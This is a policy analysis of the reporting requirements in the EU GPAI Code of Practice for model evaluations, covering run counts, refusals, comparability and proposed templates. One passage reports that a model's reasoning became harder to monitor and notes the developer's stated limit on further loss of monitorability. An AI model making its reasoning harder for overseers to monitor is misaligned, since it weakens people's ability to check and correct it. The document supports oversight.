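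Recital (c), one of the principles that precede the Code's commitments, has a sensible aim, since a provider whose model is weak in chemistry shouldn't have to write fifty pages about chemical weapons. But the provider estimates the risk partly from its evaluations, and can then use that estimate to decide how fully to describe them. In the invented hacking test, the model refused 8 of the 40 tasks. If the provider counts those refusals as failures, it may conclude that the risk is moderate and a short description will do. If that description leaves out the refusals, AI Office staff won't have the one detail that could have shown them that the risk might be higher.

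Staff could answer that the level of detail should depend on how much harm the tested ability could do, whatever the score. The Code treats cyber offence as a systemic risk for every model it covers, including those with low scores.

Whether a firm may report in less detail depends on its size, not on how dangerous its model is. A start-up with 50 employees and a large computing budget could train a very capable model and still qualify, but it may reduce the detail only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". It might be unable to pay professionals for a human baseline, but it needs no extra staff to state how many times it ran a test. Recital (h) suggests that smaller firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments, though Commitment 7 only lets them report in less detail.

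References to earlier reports can become outdated. Suppose a provider's January report on one model describes the scaffold for its hacking tests, and its June report on the next model refers back to that description. If the engineers improved the scaffold in March, the January description no longer matches the test used for the June report. The Code requires a changelog when a provider updates a report, but not a list of differences between the tests in two models' reports.

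A provider may write one report for several models only if the risk assessment for one "cannot be understood without reference to the other model(s)". A large model and a smaller one trained on its outputs might meet that condition, but saving paperwork isn't a sufficient reason to combine reports. Even when a joint report is justified, the provider could give a single token limit for the whole family although the smaller model had a much lower one.

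### Where the Code sets a minimum

The word "including" is especially useful to AI Office staff because the Code's Glossary defines a list that follows it as the minimum, rather than just examples, and as "indicative of further items". Measure 7.3(1) uses the word to introduce eight points that providers must cover when they describe the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". A provider that covers all eight has met the minimum but may still have to report more.

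Recital (i) requires readers to interpret every measure in light of the Code's objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, especially because AI changes so quickly. If a sentence has two plausible meanings, staff can argue for the one that makes risks easier to assess. The recital also calls for reading the Code together with AI Office guidance on the Act, so the Office can help settle open questions itself.

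Under Measure 10.1, a provider must be able to justify its choice of methods when the AI Office asks. This requirement would cover a decision to run a test only once, but it might not cover omitting that fact from the Model Report.

The Code also uses different words for different levels of detail. It requires only a "high-level description" of a model's architecture and of the provider's development plans for the next six months. It requires a "detailed justification" for releasing the model and a "detailed description" of evaluations in the documentation that providers keep for the AI Office. For evaluations in the Model Report, it requires "descriptions", with no adjective. The drafters presumably meant something between an overview and a full account, but that still leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

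### A dispute about the number of runs

Suppose a provider reports that its model "solved 24 of 40 tasks, or 60 percent" and doesn't mention how many times it ran the test. To see why this matters, suppose again that the model always solves 16 of the tasks, never solves 8, and has an even chance on each of the rest. Its expected score depends heavily on the number of runs and on what counts as a success:

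| Method | Expected number of tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 16 + 16 × 0.5 = 24 | 60% |
| Five runs, at least one success needed | 16 + 16 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 31.5 | 79% |
| Five runs, five successes needed | 16 + 16 × 0.5⁵ = 16.5 | 41% |

The provider's next cyber tier starts at 75 percent. If the provider ran the test five times and reported the average, it knows that the model would pass that threshold when given five attempts, but it can't know this if it ran the test only once. AI Office staff who see only a score of "60 percent" can't tell how many times the provider ran the test.

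The provider could defend leaving out the number of runs by arguing that Measure 7.3(1)(e) lists everything it must describe, and that number isn't on the list. On this reading, the list is complete because the point doesn't contain the word "including". The Glossary mentions repeated runs only as one way to show that a result is valid. Measure 10.1 requires a "detailed description" of evaluations on request, which would be pointless if the Model Report already had to contain every detail. The provider could add that it has kept the number on file and the AI Office can ask for it.

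AI Office staff could reply that the number of runs is part of "how the evaluations were conducted", which is on the list. Even if it weren't, the whole list comes under the opening words of Measure 7.3(1), which do use "including" and cover any information relevant to understanding the results. The provider must also send samples to help with "independent interpretation" of those results, so the drafters evidently expected staff to interpret the results themselves, which they can't do without knowing what the score measures.

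The AI Office has the stronger argument here because the number takes one line to report and could change how staff understand the model's position relative to a tier. The provider's best point is that Measure 10.1 exists, but the same reasoning could justify moving almost any inconvenient detail into a file available only on request.

The AI Office's argument would be weaker if the result were far from any tier, because leaving out the number of runs would matter much less. For example, if the model solved 5 percent of tasks in an average run, the expected share of tasks it solved at least once in five runs couldn't exceed 25 percent. Even under the AI Office's argument, a provider doesn't have to run more tests. If it ran the test once, it can comply by writing "one run", although AI Office staff may then question whether one was enough.

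### The case for discretion

Evaluation methods change quickly, so a fixed list of reporting fields can become outdated. A form designed for question-and-answer tests would probably have a field for the number of questions but not for an AI agent's token limit. Some fields also make no sense for some methods. For example, a benchmark has a definite number of runs, but a red-teaming exercise may be one long conversation in which the tester changes approach every few minutes.

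Forms can also encourage people to do the minimum. A provider that has filled in every field may feel no need to mention an odd result that doesn't fit any of them, even if it is the testers' most important finding. Recital (f) of the Code encourages providers to develop better methods and recognises that they may achieve equal or greater safety by other means. A rigid format could make a new method look incomplete because it doesn't produce the same numbers as the old one.

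Detailed reports could also help someone do harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, discusses this problem for tests of biological risk in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The Forum accepts that more detail can increase public trust and help researchers repeat and compare studies. But a report might also give readers dangerous information, or alert them to ways of misusing AI that they hadn't considered. The Forum proposes three levels of disclosure to balance these benefits and risks.

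This is a good reason to limit what providers publish, but a weaker one to withhold details from the AI Office, which receives the reports in confidence. The same is true of protecting trade secrets. Sending dangerous material to a regulator still carries some risk, because someone could steal it. But most of the details that the Code leaves out, such as the number of runs, confidence intervals and grader error rates, would not help a terrorist.

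### Reports that are hard to compare

GovAI's October 2026 report on biological risk, by Sudarshan, Kara and colleagues, finds that the current requirements give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate these risks. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. The AI Office also has limited insight into how providers monitor and respond to worrying findings before and after release.

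An invented example shows how much the format alone can matter. Suppose novices complete a laboratory task 20 percent of the time without a model and 40 percent of the time with it. One provider could report that the model adds 20 percentage points. A second could report that it makes success twice as likely. A third could report that it multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, because

(0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 2.7

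A provider can describe the same result accurately in several ways. If a model raised the success rate from 2 to 4 percent, its provider could report that the model makes success twice as likely or that it adds 2 percentage points. A reader who saw only "twice as likely" couldn't tell this model from one that doubled a much higher success rate. If every provider gave the success rates with and without the model and the number of participants, AI Office staff could calculate the other figures themselves.

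GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

- evaluating the risks of trusted access programmes;
- setting up processes for monitoring models after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents;
- reporting how well safeguards perform and how well they withstand misuse;
- linking each capability threshold to a named response;
- reporting in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks.

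The recommendation about thresholds goes further than the Code, which requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards a provider would need at each tier. A provider could meet that requirement by writing "enhanced deployment controls". If it had to name a specific response, it might instead write that it would block certain requests or restrict the model to approved users, and staff could later check whether it had done so.

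GovAI also points out that the Commission uses the Code when assessing companies that haven't signed it. Vague requirements therefore affect those companies too. A non-signatory could argue that its two-paragraph description is as good as what the Code requires, and staff would have no agreed format to compare it with.

Discretion can also put the most open providers at a disadvantage. Suppose two providers both score 60 percent. One reports only the score, while the other also reports eight refusals, an unreliable grader and a confidence interval that almost reaches the next tier. The second provider has shown AI Office staff where to look for problems and will probably receive more questions, even though its tests were no worse. A common minimum would reduce this disadvantage because both would have to disclose the same basic facts.

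### Value judgements that look like technical choices

Martino Lena objects instead that the Code identifies the stages at which providers must disclose information but leaves them to define what is relevant and how to describe it. A provider can meet the requirements while disclosing very little. If it discloses more, it does so by choice, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with safety. In Martino Lena's view, many of the decisions that the provider leaves out aren't purely technical.

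One example is OpenAI's cautious decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, which the system card presents as part of the method. Another is its finding that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and stated that it wouldn't accept any further loss of monitorability. Better science might measure the loss more accurately, but it couldn't determine how much is acceptable.

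Martino Lena's last example is about outside testing. Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later it committed to embedded outside evaluators. Regulators shouldn't have to rely on a company's good faith, or on its commercial interests happening to favour safety, even though both decisions may have been reasonable.

To make such decisions visible, Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that the AI Office would own and maintain. It would list the steps in a model's life that require a value judgement, and could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. For each step, the provider would have to state what it decided and on what principles, but the taxonomy wouldn't prescribe the answer. Over time, AI Office staff could see which positions were common, which companies were consistent outliers, and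 whether the outliers had good reasons.

For the hacking test, the taxonomy might contain an entry for "treatment of refusals". One provider would write that it counts refusals as failures because it wants to measure what ordinary users can get from the model. Another would write that it counts them as successes because it would rather be too cautious. Staff could then challenge the first provider's reason, for instance by pointing out that criminals often find ways around refusals.

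A taxonomy isn't always the simplest solution, though. If both providers reported the number of refusals, staff could calculate the score either way without knowing which principle each provider preferred. A taxonomy would be more useful where no extra number would settle the matter, as with the loss of monitorability. But providers could treat it as a formality and copy the same acceptable-sounding principle into every entry, so the AI Office would have to question their answers as well as collect them.

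### What public documents can show

Because Model Reports are normally confidential, outsiders can't directly observe how providers have used their discretion. They can study system cards and published safety policies, which contain some of the same information.

Evidence suggests that companies often leave out useful details when nobody tells them which to include. Reed and colleagues found missing details in public reports on chemical and biological tests, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found them in companies' accounts of elicitation.

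In the broadest study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' risk policies against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting measures already in their peers' policies.

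The results were weaker for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the policies closest to the subject of a Model Report. The median was 17 percent, and even a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would reach only 39 percent. The researchers suggest that companies may still need to develop some of the necessary methods.

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. The researchers conclude that this flexibility may be practical but limits what regulators can verify. The Code also uses "appropriate" often, but its Glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory that describes its testing as "appropriate" should therefore be able to explain what the testing was meant to achieve and why it was enough.

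Some companies weakened their commitments over time without providing changelogs that justified the changes, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible correction from a lower standard. AI Office staff should find this easier, because the Code requires signatories to explain how and why they have updated their policies and Model Reports.

These scores don't show that any company has breached the Code. The researchers applied stricter criteria than the Code's and assessed policies rather than evaluation reports. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may also do more or less in practice than it has written down, and a signatory might send the AI Office a thorough Model Report but publish only a short summary.

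Companies' own descriptions don't settle how much detail is enough either. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that its Frontier Governance Framework describes how its safety practices align with the Code. But if the Code requires only a "description", a company can align with it by writing either a page or a paragraph.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding check, in which auditors would assess a company's systems and practices against relevant standards and verify its claims about safety and security. They would need deep and secure access to non-public information for both tasks. Without that access, someone reading a system card can see that it omits the number of runs, but can't find out whether the provider ran the test five times and discarded four results.

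Public documents can still help AI Office staff in a dispute, because they show what providers are able to report. If a company told the AI Office that confidence intervals or human baselines were too difficult or too sensitive to include, staff could point to a competitor that had already published them.

### How to tighten the requirements without a new law

The quickest option is for the AI Office to publish guidance stating, for example, that "how the evaluations were conducted" covers the number of tasks, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. Recital (i) already requires readers to take AI Office guidance on the Act into account, so the Code's text wouldn't have to change. In a statement published with the Code, the independent experts who chaired the drafting asked the Office to provide guidance "on an ongoing basis" on how to comply as AI develops.

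The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code, Commitment 8, which deals with who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (favouring a reading that makes a rule effective in practice). It then looks at good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns its conclusions into a list of priorities and a checklist.

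The same approach would work well for Measure 7.3. The arguments about the number of runs already follow its first three steps. Proportionality would favour details that are easy to report, such as the number of runs, over details that require new research. *Effet utile* would count against a reading that let a provider satisfy the measure with a score nobody could interpret. A checklist would then spare staff and providers the same argument over every report.

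The AI Office also explains its views at meetings of the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with the companies that have signed it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Office addressed clauses in some companies' policies that let them go ahead with a riskier model if a competitor has already released something similarly dangerous. It told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office could use these meetings to explain what a good evaluation entry looks like, but outside evaluators and companies that haven't signed the Code would find written guidance easier to follow.

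A template would make reports easier to compare. The Code's transparency chapter already has one, the Model Documentation Form. A similar form for evaluations could have fields for a few basic facts about every test and space for everything else. It could include GovAI's standard format for biological results and take many of its fields from STREAM.

To discourage box-ticking, the form should let a provider write that it didn't measure something or that the field doesn't apply, as long as it gives a reason. The Code already has a similar rule for serious incidents. Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information that a provider must report, such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events, and a provider that doesn't yet have some of this information must say so in its report. If the same rule applied to evaluations, staff could see that a human baseline was missing and judge the provider's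 explanation.

Other groups are working on formats that the AI Office could adopt. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has a working group that will contribute to voluntary guidance and reporting conventions for biological evaluations (NTI, 2026). The group's initial scope includes general-purpose models. Participation is by invitation, and participants may not attribute remarks to individuals or their organisations, which should help them discuss the limitations of published tests frankly. But NTI doesn't publish the list of members, so the AI Office would need to consult more widely before basing a requirement on the group's work.

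Guidance and templates can't contradict the Code. For instance, as long as Measure 7.3 includes the words "where applicable", the AI Office can't demand a human baseline for every test without a revision of the Code. The drafting chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first around July 2027. They thought a review could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting process, and wanted emergency updates to be possible in very rare cases. Martino Lena wants the next revision to introduce the taxonomy of value judgements.

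A revised Code could reward providers for using a template without making it compulsory. There is a precedent in Measure 8.1, under which a provider that follows a specific list of arrangements is presumed to have met its duty to define responsibilities, though it may choose other arrangements. Under Measure 7.3, a provider that completes the template could likewise be presumed to have described an evaluation adequately. A provider with an unusual method could still write its own account, but would have to convince the AI Office that it was equally informative. Keeping the template optional would also limit the risk that providers withdraw from a stricter Code.

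More detail will help only if the AI Office has enough people to read it. The drafting chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but still wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A common format would reduce some of the reading work, because staff could find the same facts in the same place in every report.

Technical standards could eventually settle much of what counts as enough detail. Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Recital (d) of the Code also allows for the possibility that providers rely on international standards. But experts first have to agree on what to measure, and in some areas they haven't. GovAI's June 2026 report on safeguards against biological misuse, which makes seven recommendations for a common standard,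 found no agreement on how to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable.

The Code already uses outside standards for the security section of the Model Report. Measure 7.3(3) requires a provider to describe how far its protections against theft align with international standards or other guidance, such as a report by the research organisation RAND. If the AI Office endorsed a reporting standard for evaluations, a similar sentence in Measure 7.3(1) would let a provider state that it had followed the standard and explain any exceptions.
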